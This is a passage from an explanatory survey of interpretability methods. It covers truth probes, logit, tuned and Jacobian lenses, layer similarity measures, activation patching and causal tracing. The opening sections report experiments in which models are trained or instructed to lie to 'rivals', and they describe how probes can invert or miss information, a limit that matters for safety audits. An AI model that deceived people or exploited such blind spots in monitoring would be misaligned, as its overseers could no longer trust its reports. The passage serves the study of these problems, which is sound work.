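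A probe that ranks answers backwards may have been measuring something other than its intended target from the start. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which the prompt tells a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, that it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the required answer are always opposite with a rival but identical with an ally, so a probe trained only on ally prompts could be tracking either.

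Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave rivals a false answer every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials detected the truth in rival trials with an AUROC of 0.006, so it detected the required answer almost perfectly. A probe trained on both kinds of trial detected the truth from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000. This second probe had about twice as many training examples and may have been decoding a copy of the bit in the prompt. Even so, the experiment shows that the truth can still be easy to decode when a probe is inverted.

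The opposite-day control addresses the simplest form of this objection, because the facts and the expected answer differ there too. The wording of the context alone can't explain the inversion either, because Lampinen and colleagues scored both answers in the same context. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a similar design for this reason, placing true and false answers under the same persona prompt.

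However, opposite day is only one way to separate facts from expected answers. The probe might track what the model would say without the opposite-day rule, which a role-play could also change. Lampinen and colleagues trained the probe only on generic questions, outside the two conversations. A more decisive test would be to train it on factual labels from several role-plays and apply it to new ones. Their experiment shows that a fixed direction stopped tracking the facts, but without that test we can't conclude that the model stopped representing them. They favour role-play as the explanation over a change in the model's knowledge or beliefs.

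Retraining the probe for every context can create a different error, by making the representation appear to change more than it does. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals. Probes retrained on the ally trials of each variant had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals. Most of this variation came from the retraining, since a single probe trained on another variant and then left unchanged scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them. Without that comparison, the lowest AUROCs might suggest that some instructions had reversed the representation.

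### Related experiments

No other group appears to have rerun the two conversations, but several have asked similar questions. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) reported a contrasting result in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and tested false claims that those people would have believed, such as that a luminiferous ether exists. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning the model to play a character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. Prompting also changed the model's answers but changed its representation of truth very little.

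Sturgeon and colleagues read statements from the user's message rather than the model's answer, but they got similar results when they moved the statements into the model's turn. Their results may instead differ from Lampinen's because of the models, the subjects or the way the role develops over a conversation, but neither study separates these explanations.

Probes trained on a single exchange have also failed in longer ones. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested probes that detect whether a request lacks information needed to answer it. In multi-turn conversations, their AUROC fell to between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of four models. Probes trained on multi-turn conversations reached about 0.93, but a classifier that used only the words of the users' messages reached 0.91. The probes' higher score may therefore reflect the dataset more than the models' internal representations. In *Not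 One Belief* (2026), the output of a probe trained only on the first turn tracked the answer that Qwen2.5-7B kept in later turns.

Some representations show no consistent drift. For example, *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) followed four attributes of a speaker's persona through dialogues and found no consistent change with the number of turns. Together, the results support testing a probe on later turns before relying on it there, rather than assuming every direction will eventually reverse.

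In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) looked for the process across layers that might produce such reversals. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements with an instruction either to be honest or to lie, and calculated a factuality direction for each instruction. The two directions were nearly parallel when they first emerged, began to diverge around layer 9 of 32, and were almost opposite by the later layers. True and false statements remained easy to separate under both instructions, so the lying instruction changed the direction that represented factuality without removing the information.

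Yang and colleagues then copied average activations from the lying runs into the honest ones. Doing this for a handful of attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, shifted the model's answers towards lying and produced the rotation. Doing it for randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the behaviour and the rotation probably share a cause, rather than one producing the other. In this experiment, a probe trained on honest answers could work at an early layer and fail at a late one, whereas in Lampinen's conversations the inversion was present as soon as factuality became readable.

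## How can a prediction be read at each layer?

A lens converts an activation into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, which gives a ranked list of tokens for each layer and token position. Since the vocabulary is the same at every layer, an analyst can compare these lists across layers. Unlike a probe, which tests for a property the analyst chose in advance, such as whether a statement is true, a lens needs neither a chosen property nor labelled examples. The three main lenses all apply the model's output matrix as the last step, but they differ in what they substitute for the layers they skip.

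### The logit lens

To make a prediction, a transformer rescales its final activation and multiplies it by the output matrix W_U, which has one row per token:

scores = W_U · norm(h(L,t))

Here L is the last layer. A function called softmax then turns the scores, or logits, into probabilities. The logit lens, which dates from a 2020 blog post about GPT-2, leaves out everything that the layers above l add to the residual stream:

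logit lens = softmax(W_U · norm(h(l,t)))

The result is what the model would predict if it stopped at layer l. In GPT-2, these predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one. For example, after the words "model with 175", the top prediction was "million" at earlier layers and a comma at the final layer.

Belrose and colleagues found the method much less reliable in other models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token itself rather than a plausible next one. Even readings that look sensible can be biased. To measure this bias, they averaged the lens's probability for each token over a large body of text and compared the result with the average of the model's final predictions. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, was 4 to 5 bits at most layers.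 It was only 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model. With a bias this large, much of the change from layer to layer is predictable without looking at the text, so not all of it can be interpreted as the model responding to evidence.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens is the correction that Belrose and colleagues proposed. It inserts a learned matrix and offset, the "translator" described earlier, before the output step:

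tuned lens = softmax(W_U · norm(A(l) h(l,t) + b(l)))

The matrix A(l) corrects for basis mismatch, and the offset b(l) stands in for whatever the later layers add on average. Training starts from the logit lens, with A(l) as the identity matrix, and leaves the model itself unchanged. It minimises the average KL divergence between the model's final probabilities p and the lens's probabilities q:

KL = Σ p(v) log[p(v) / q(v)]

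The sum runs over all tokens v. If there are only two tokens, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5 while the lens gives 0.25 and 0.75, the divergence is about 0.21 bits. It would be zero if the probabilities matched. The lens is trained to match the model's output rather than to predict the correct next word, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts about language that the model lacks.

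The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models. It was also far less biased in GPT-Neo-2.7B. On one passage, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for that model before layer 21, but the tuned lens did. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it, with little or no loss.

Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lens depends on the same information as the model. They searched for the directions in an activation that most influenced the lens's prediction, then removed those directions from the model's activations. The model's output tended to change disproportionately too. In another experiment, they found that examples that take many training steps to learn also tend to be classified at later layers.

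### The Jacobian lens

A lens trained to match the output can rely on any correlation that helps. Suppose two entries of an activation, a and b, are always equal in ordinary text, and the later layers compute the score for "red" as 2a. A trained lens could use 2a, 2b or a + b equally well, although changing b would not change the model's score. The derivative of the score distinguishes the two entries, because it is 2 with respect to a and 0 with respect to b.

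In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a lens based on such derivatives in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, here with one entry for each pair of an intermediate and a final activation entry. Building the lens takes three steps:

1. Run the model on about 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each.
2. For every passage, compute how a small change to h(l,t) would affect the final activations at position t and at every later position t′.
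3. Average these derivatives over positions and passages to get one matrix per layer.

In symbols,

J(l) = average of ∂h(L,t′)/∂h(l,t) over all passages and all t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens = softmax(W_U · norm(J(l) h(l,t)))

If J(l) were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, a word at the top of the list is one that the activation makes the model more likely to produce now or later, in an average context. Barez and colleagues describe the logit lens as tracing predictions and the Jacobian lens as decoding "computational dispositions".

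Computing J(l) takes one backward pass through the model for every entry of the final activation. That means thousands of passes per passage of text, though analysts can run many at once. After that, each reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that, with only ten passages of text, the method recovered unstated concepts better than the other two lenses.

### One prompt through three lenses

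One of the prompts that Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the answer "red", which the model can reach only by way of an unstated intermediate step, "Mars". The top readings were approximately as follows:

| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 38% | noise | nothing meaningful | noise |
| 38% to 58% | fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | "red" | "color" |
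| Above 58% | "Mars", then "red" | "red" | "Mars", then "red" |
| Last few layers | "red" | "red" | "red" |

The other two lenses suggest that the model computed "Mars" before the answer, but an analyst with only the tuned lens might conclude that the model had the answer by 38% depth and only confirmed it in the remaining layers. At some layers, "Mars" appears in the tuned lens's list, but below predictions of the output. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens infers what kind of word the answer will be and then outputs the most likely word of that kind.

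The Jacobian lens recovered the most intermediate steps on each of six sets of prompts where those steps were known. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and word associations, but larger for the others, which included poetry, multilingual prompts and typing errors. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost nothing on the two sets where the reading position was a full stop or a line break.

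The ranking reverses when the task is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at this at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. The tuned lens is therefore a good choice for measuring how early the output becomes predictable, but a poor one for studying what the model computes along the way.

### Intermediate steps in Claude models

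A word in the readings could be a by-product that the model never uses. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping words inside the activations. Each token has a direction at each layer, given by its row of W_U J(l). The researchers measured how strongly two tokens' directions were present in an activation, swapped the two amounts and let the model continue.

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" produces "spider" at intermediate layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" at every token position changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts like this, swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

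Swapping the intermediates took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers. This suggests that the first swap changed an intermediate step, rather than changing the answer directly through a trace of "8" in the "spider" direction. If such a trace were responsible, both swaps should work at the same depth.

Arithmetic shows the order of steps more clearly. Opus 4.5 had to complete "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". In the readings, 21 reached first place at about 71% depth, 42 roughly eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching located the steps at the same depths.

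In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues divide the readings into three bands:

- In roughly the first third of the network, the readings are mostly noise.
- From about 38% to 92% depth, they include abstract concepts that often stay near the top of the list over neighbouring tokens.
- In the last few layers, they switch to the next token.

For instance, when the model copied a sentence after being told to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" was the top prediction at a range of layers partway through the word "crookedly". In the final layers, the letters that complete the word replaced it.

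The noise in the first third of the layers might come from a weakness of the lens, since its averaged derivatives have to summarise the most layers there. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, but they also found a change at the same depth without using the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a weighted mixture of the embeddings of two countries. In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as they adjusted the mixture. From about 38% depth, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly. So something in the model does change around that depth, but earlier layers might still contain concepts that a better lens could read.

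### Early guesses and later revisions

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to study the early layers. They gave GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and recorded the most likely next token at every layer. They also ranked each model's tokens by frequency. The ten most common make up about a quarter of Wikipedia's text.

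At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% at the last layer. About 80% of those early predictions changed by the last layer. When the first layer's top token was outside the 1,000 most common, it changed nearly every time. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". On their account, the early layers have gathered little context, so the model defaults to common words and replaces them as later layers gather more.

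However, the tuned lens would produce common words even if the first layer's activation contained no information about the next token. It would then minimise its training loss by giving the model's average prediction for every input, with a very common token at the top. Gurnee and colleagues found something close to this in the early layers of Sonnet 4.5. The learned matrix was almost the identity there, and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from its offset, which is the same for every input.

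Gupta and colleagues ran several checks for such an artefact:

- They found that the lens's average probability for each token matched the model's final average. A lens that gave the average prediction every time would pass this test too.
- They argued that a biased lens should favour common words at every layer, and it does so only at early ones. But a lens that falls back on averages would do so mainly where the activations contain little information, which is also at early layers.
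- They retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers.

The retraining is the best evidence that the lens isn't just reproducing the frequencies it was trained on. But all words share one offset, so training the lens to predict other common words could also raise "the" in its predictions. The logit lens instead shows mostly rare tokens in the early layers, but its readings there are too unreliable to settle the question. The safest conclusion is that little beyond word frequency can be read in the first layers. It is still uncertain whether the model itself uses common words as provisional guesses.

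Gupta and colleagues' results on questions with fixed options are stronger because they include a test that needs no lens. In multiple-choice questions, the letters A to D rose to the top of the tuned lens's ranking in the first half of the model, and their order changed in the second half. The researchers then took an activation from a run in which the model was judging a sentence's sentiment and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with A, B, C or D when the insertion was at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was at a later one. The tuned lens correctly indicated where this transition would occur in three of the four models. It failed in Llama3-8B, partly because "neutral", which wasn't one of the options, stayed near the top.

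Gupta and colleagues also report that easier tokens settle earlier. In three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token reached the top of Pythia-6.9B's list at about layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Words like "the" reached the top at about layer 5, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. The result for "the" is hard to interpret because the lens ranks such words first for most inputs anyway. The ordering was similar when they recorded the last time a token entered the top ranks instead of the first, so lucky early matches are a less likely explanation. Their early-exit test, which checks how often the top token at a layer matches the final output, uses the same lens and so adds little independent support.

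### Basis mismatch and single words

The tuned and Jacobian lenses are both meant to correct for basis mismatch, but they do so differently. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's direction for a token had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the logit lens's direction for the same token, while the Jacobian lens's direction was nearly perpendicular to both. Between 38% and 58% depth, the similarity between the Jacobian and logit lenses' directions rose to around 0.7, and in the final layers the directions from all three lenses aligned.

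Each lens also uses the same matrix at a given layer for every context, so neither can track a concept whose direction changes with the surrounding text, as the factuality direction did in the conversations Lampinen and colleagues studied.

Another limit is that the Jacobian lens has a direction only for concepts that are single tokens. "Prompt injection" shows up as two separate words that the reader has to connect, and "blackmail" has no direction because it takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary. The list also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any indication of which belongs to which.

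Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the lens to about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that lead up to it, averaged the activations just before the word would appear, and adjusted the result for how activations normally vary. The resulting directions cover longer words, but they come from correlations and share some of the tuned lens's problems.

The readings also cover only a small part of each activation. At any layer, the best-fitting combination of token directions explains at most 10% of the variance. That part has a disproportionate effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, the model was asked to think of an item in a category and name it. Gurnee and colleagues split each item's vector into a part made of token directions, which accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the first part for another item's put that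 item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

Other computations don't appear in the readings. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right place, but no character counts appeared in the readings. Swapping the directions for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the readings and the same swap changed its answer. The absence of a piece of information from the readings is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks it, which matters when lenses are used in safety audits.

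### A failed test on GPT-2

A small independent test on GPT-2 was much less favourable to the Jacobian lens. It measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token over 60 prompts. On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank for that token was often in the thousands at early layers, compared with 43 or better for the logit lens. On GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens did better at one of the 23 layers tested, where both ranks were about 220 and differed by one place.

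A simple programming error is unlikely to be the cause. The code reproduced the logit lens exactly when J(l) was the identity matrix, and the derivatives it computed agreed with direct measurements. Increasing the number of passages from 30 to 150 made little difference.

Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in J(l) did appear to help, and the Jacobian lens then won at 7 of 11 layers. But its top readings across all 60 prompts were only nine different tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often the right answer, so a lens can score well on this measure without reading anything specific to the prompt.

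The main reply to the negative result is that next-token prediction is the wrong test. Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token in Sonnet 4.5, and they consider this a feature of the method. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, as the write-up of the GPT-2 test acknowledged.

This reply doesn't explain why the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens one to five places ahead, even though its average includes the effects on later positions. On GPT-2 medium, the gap was larger at five places ahead than at one. Still, the test didn't check the main claim for the lens, that it can recover an unstated intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large production models and say they don't know how their findings depend on model size. Outside researchers reproduced some of the results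 on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens built from only 25 passages. The GPT-2 result is a good reason not to assume that the Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens in a small model, but it doesn't contradict the findings in large ones.

### Why averaging favours steady effects

An average of many Jacobians need not resemble any of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive the averaging. Let K(c,τ) be the Jacobian that describes how a change at one token position in context c affects the final activation τ positions later. For a direction v of length one, they define three quantities:

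- Magnitude, a(v), is the average size of the effect K(c,τ)v. It is large if the effect grows through the layers and persists over later tokens.
- Lag coherence, ρ_τ(v), is the share of this size that remains after averaging over later positions within each context.
- Context coherence, ρ_c(v), is the share of the remainder that survives averaging over contexts.

The strength of the direction in the lens is exactly their product:

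‖J(l)v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Consider three directions that each affect a single number in the final activation:

| Effect of the direction | Magnitude | Lag coherence | Context coherence | Strength in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 at every position in every context | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5, with a sign that flips at each token | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +5 in three contexts out of four, −5 in the other | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

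The direction with the flipping sign affects the model more than the steady +2, but the lens doesn't detect it at all. Ostrow and colleagues give an example of low context coherence: a prompt containing the statement that today is opposite day, which changes how the model has to process everything else.

The theory accounts for several of the results from Claude. An instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits applies to the whole text, so its effects should be steady from token to token. The small share of variance is also unsurprising, because the formula doesn't include variance. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens selects can explain almost none of the variance or almost all of it.

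The theory doesn't fully explain the experiment with line lengths. The running character count became readable through the lens as soon as the question required it, even though a count that changes at every token might seem a poor candidate. Readability evidently depends on how the model uses the information as well as on how quickly the information changes.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. They built a lens for the middle layer of each model from 512 Wikipedia articles, then measured the three quantities on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. The lens's leading directions scored highest on all three, and the scores fell steadily down the ranking. The leading directions were also consistently more coherent than random ones. These results partly follow from the method, since the lens ranks directions by the product of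 the three quantities. But the ranking also carried over to kinds of writing not used to build the lens, and the separate scores show that no single quantity is responsible for it.

A more demanding test used a small transformer trained on artificial sequences. Three hidden variables generated each sequence, and Ostrow and colleagues controlled how long each variable kept its state and how fast it rotated through its possible values. They predicted how the lens would rank the three variables. When only persistence differed, their prediction was correct in every training run. When only rotation speed differed, it was correct in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. The results for context coherence were noisier, and some of the lens's directions matched other patterns in the data.

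The same analysis suggests how to build lenses for information that changes quickly. Ostrow and colleagues multiply each Jacobian by a wave of frequency ω before averaging:

J_ω(l) = average of e^(−iωτ) K(c,τ) over contexts and later positions

At ω = 0, this is the ordinary average. At ω = π, the multiplier alternates between −1 and +1, so effects that flip sign at every token add up and steady ones cancel. The direction in the table whose sign flips would then have a strength of 5. In the artificial task, changing ω revealed the hidden variables that rotated at the matching speed, although these results come from a single training run. Ostrow and colleagues propose using such lenses to find grammatical information, which changes from word to word, but they haven't yet tried them on a full-sized language model.

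## Which layers do which part of the work?

A lens can show at which layer an answer becomes readable, but not which layers produced it. Researchers use two groups of methods to investigate this. Descriptive methods record activations and compare them from layer to layer. Causal methods remove or replace something at one layer and measure how the rest of the computation changes.

### Probing every layer

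In 2017, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio published one of the first studies to train a separate linear probe on every layer. In the image classifiers they examined, accuracy rose steadily with depth because each layer made the classes easier to separate with a straight boundary. The later layers received the picture only through the earlier ones, so they couldn't hold any information about it that the earlier layers lacked.

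A rising curve is harder to interpret in a transformer because attention can also bring information into a token's vector from other positions. A curve for the last token therefore combines the effects of information arriving and being reformatted, and an analyst has to probe other positions to tell them apart.

### Comparing layers by similarity

Probes need labelled examples, but similarity measures do not. The best known is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. Suppose X and Y contain the activations for the same n inputs at two layers, with one row per input, and every column has a mean of zero. In its linear form,

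CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if the two layers arrange the inputs identically, apart from a rotation and a change of scale. It is 0 if no entry at one layer correlates with any entry at the other.

Ignoring rotations makes CKA robust to basis mismatch, but it also means that a probe may fail to transfer between two layers with a CKA of 1. The measure has other distortions:

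- High-variance directions dominate it. Suppose each layer has two uncorrelated entries with variances of 100 and 1. If the first entries are identical and the second ones unrelated, CKA is 100² / (100² + 1²), or 0.9999. One input that lies far from all the others can have the same effect.
- Small samples inflate it. Two layers with 4,096 random, unrelated entries each would score about 0.98 on 100 inputs.

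The outlier dimensions that Belrose and colleagues found in Pythia 12B are a real example of the first problem. Plain cosine similarity has this problem too. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that the activations of neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 70B often have cosine similarities close to 1. They attribute this to the fact that transformer activations tend to point in broadly the same direction whatever the input. They learned more by comparing each layer's contribution with the residual stream it adds to.

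### Trajectories and clusters

Another approach treats the residual stream vector at one token as a point that moves twice in each layer, or 64 times in a 32-layer model. In an exploratory experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the vector grew longer over the layers and changed direction less and less. The experimenters then moved the point to other places in the plane of its first two principal components. It tended to move back towards its usual position if they moved it in the early layers, but not if they moved it halfway through the layers or later. Early layers may therefore correct some disturbances, but the plane covers only two of 4,096 dimensions, and even the early displacements had not disappeared by the last layer.

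Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, follow groups of inputs rather than a single vector. They use persistent homology, a technique for describing the shape of a set of points at every scale at once:

1. Run labelled inputs through a classifier and record their activations at several layers.
2. At each layer, link any two inputs whose activations are no further apart than a distance ε.
3. Increase ε from zero, and record when clusters of linked inputs merge and which classes they contain.

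If points within a distance ε of each other are linked, four inputs whose activations lie at 0, 1, 5 and 6 on a line form two clusters at ε = 1, which merge at ε = 4. If a later layer moved the second pair to 9 and 10, the clusters would stay apart until ε = 8, which would suggest that the layer had separated the groups further. Distances don't depend on which directions a layer uses, so layers can be compared even when their bases don't match. However, the analyst has to allow for activations growing longer with depth, since this alone can increase the distances.

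Athreya and Rosen want to know where a network separates its classes, so they track only clusters and ignore loops and other shapes. They also describe earlier work by Alsallakh and colleagues, who found that early layers of image classifiers separated broad groups of classes and later layers separated the individual classes.

### Why middle layers often have the most useful representations

Software that needs a vector to represent a text often takes it from a model's last layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Picking the best of many layers gives the intermediate ones some advantage by luck, but luck probably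 doesn't explain an average improvement of 16% over 32 tasks.

To explain the result, Skean and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads out the tokens of a text. They took the eigenvalues λ(i) of the table of dot products between the token vectors, divided each by their sum to get p(i), and computed an entropy:

S = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

The entropy S is 0 if all the token vectors lie along one line, and log 2, or about 0.69, if they spread equally over two directions. In Pythia 410M, the entropy drops sharply in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues interpret this drop as the model discarding irrelevant detail while keeping what matters.

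This can't be the full explanation. BERT, an older model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer, show no such pronounced drop, yet their middle layers also did best. In four of the five vision transformers that Skean and colleagues examined, accuracy increased up to the final layer. The exception was AIM, which predicts image patches one after another, as GPT predicts words. They conclude that this kind of training produces the middle-layer peak, but BERT wasn't trained that way. They also suggest that the last layer specialises in the training task. That would explain BERT's result, but not that of BEiT, a vision model trained to fill in missing patches, whose last layer did best.

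*Brain-Language Model Alignment*, a 2025 review of studies that compare model activations with recordings of brain activity, reports a similar pattern. In several of the studies, the match was best in the middle or middle-to-late layers. None of these results means that the middle layers perform most of the model's computation. A middle-layer vector can be good for sorting texts by topic because later layers have not yet converted it into a prediction of one particular word.

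### Letter counts that do not reach the answer

The standard objection to layerwise probing is that a probe may find something the network never uses. Hewitt and Liang's control task partly addresses this by training a probe on random labels. Each word keeps the same label wherever it appears, so the probe can succeed only by memorising. If a part-of-speech probe is 97% accurate and the same kind of probe reaches 90% on the control task, the difference, called selectivity, is only seven points, and the high accuracy is weak evidence about the activations.

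In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) considered control tasks unnecessary because they tested their probes on words absent from the training data, which rules out memorising whole words. But neither control tasks nor unseen test words address the main objection, as their results show.

When asked how often a letter occurs in a word, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models were right about a third of the time, which is no better than chance because the three possible answers were equally common. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", and Llama's answers were close to random. Yet linear probes on the word's last token recovered the right count with over 80% accuracy at most layers. At the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was consistently below 80%. Some of the information was therefore lost between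 the two tokens, but much of it was still available at the last one.

Datta and colleagues argue that late layers suppress the right answer. They used the logit lens to measure the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer's attention heads widened this gap by about 9 percentage points and its MLP by about 8. But they measured it only on questions the model got wrong, where the gap has to end up positive, so some of the widening comes from that selection. Activation patching gives some independent support, since restoring one late attention head to its state on the original prompt made the correct answer less likely. The late layers may still mostly promote a default answer rather than suppress the correct one.

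Interventions are a more direct reply to the objection. In amnesic probing, the analyst removes from an activation the part that lies along the probe's direction w:

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), deleting the part of h along w leaves h̃ = (0, 4), and the network continues from there. A property can occupy several directions, so researchers often train a new probe on what is left and repeat the process. If the network's performance drops, the network probably relied on the property, unless the deletion also damaged something else. Barez and colleagues also describe the reverse test, copying only the part along w from an input that has the property into one that lacks it. Deletion tests whether the information is necessary for a behaviour, and copying tests whether it is enough to produce it.

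### Skipping and swapping layers

The simplest way to test a whole layer is to skip it by setting h(l+1,t) = h(l,t). A related test is to swap two neighbouring layers. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, the remaining layers still receive a usable input.

Language models can still perform well when some of their layers are skipped or removed. Vedang Lad and colleagues found in 2024 that skipping layers affected models much less in the middle than at the start or end. Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Csordás and colleagues, who summarise both results, point out that performance on mathematics does suffer.

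Which layers appear to matter depends on the test. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), removing early layers had the largest effect on retrieval and on the probability the model assigns to a text. Middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning and for generating text. Measuring only how well the model scores existing answers could therefore make the middle and deep layers look dispensable, even though the model relies on them to write its own answers.

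Like language models, protein models can use their layers unevenly. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) examined 26 protein models and found that most of the computation useful for later tasks was often concentrated in some layers, while the others made small refinements.

### Patching one cell at a time

Skipping a layer affects every token, so to locate a single piece of information, researchers apply activation patching to one layer and one token position at a time, covering every combination of the two. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) use short stories about families, each ending with an incomplete sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's". They change one relation, for instance from "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changes. They then run the model on the changed story with one activation copied from its run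 on the original.

Let D be the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one. The recovery is

recovery = [D(patched) − D(changed)] / [D(original) − D(changed)]

with negative values set to zero. If D is 4 for the original story, −2 for the changed one and 1 after the patch, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5.

High recovery at the changed word means that, at that layer, the word's meaning has not yet spread to later tokens, or that later layers will still copy it from there to the last token. High recovery at the last token means that the information has already arrived and no later layer adds anything that contradicts it. Comparing the two positions across layers shows when the information moves. The method takes a lot of compute, because a 100-token story in a 32-layer model has 3,200 token-layer pairs, each requiring its own run.

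### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

Causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the same grid to look for facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, explain it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model, GPT-J, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. After the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", the probability is 0.001. They then restore the original activation at token t and layer l:

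tracing effect = P(Seattle | noise, restored h(l,t)) − P(Seattle | noise)

Restoring a single layer often has too small an effect, so researchers restore a window of several neighbouring layers. The effect can then be located only to within a few layers. Hase and colleagues used a window of five layers and restored only the MLP outputs.

Meng and colleagues found the largest average effects in early-to-middle MLP layers. They used this result to choose the layer for ROME, their method of changing a fact by editing an MLP's weights. By default, ROME edits layer 6 of the 28 layers in GPT-J. The method works well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where facts are stored.

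Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing finds where individual facts are stored. If it does, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts with a large tracing effect there. Across 652 facts, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

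ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variance probably comes from the failures at the last layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But this also weakens the original argument, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at layer 6 is no evidence that the fact was stored there.

The mismatch also held for other editing methods, models and datasets. Hase and colleagues then designed editing tasks closer to causal tracing, including one where the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite the noise. Tracing did predict success on this task, but always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better than following the tracing results. Tracing measures where information passes through the activations for one prompt, whereas an edit adds something new to the weights. Later layers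 can use whatever an edited layer adds to the residual stream, so there is no strong reason to expect the best layer to edit to be the one where the model retrieved the original fact.

### Following a two-step question through the layers

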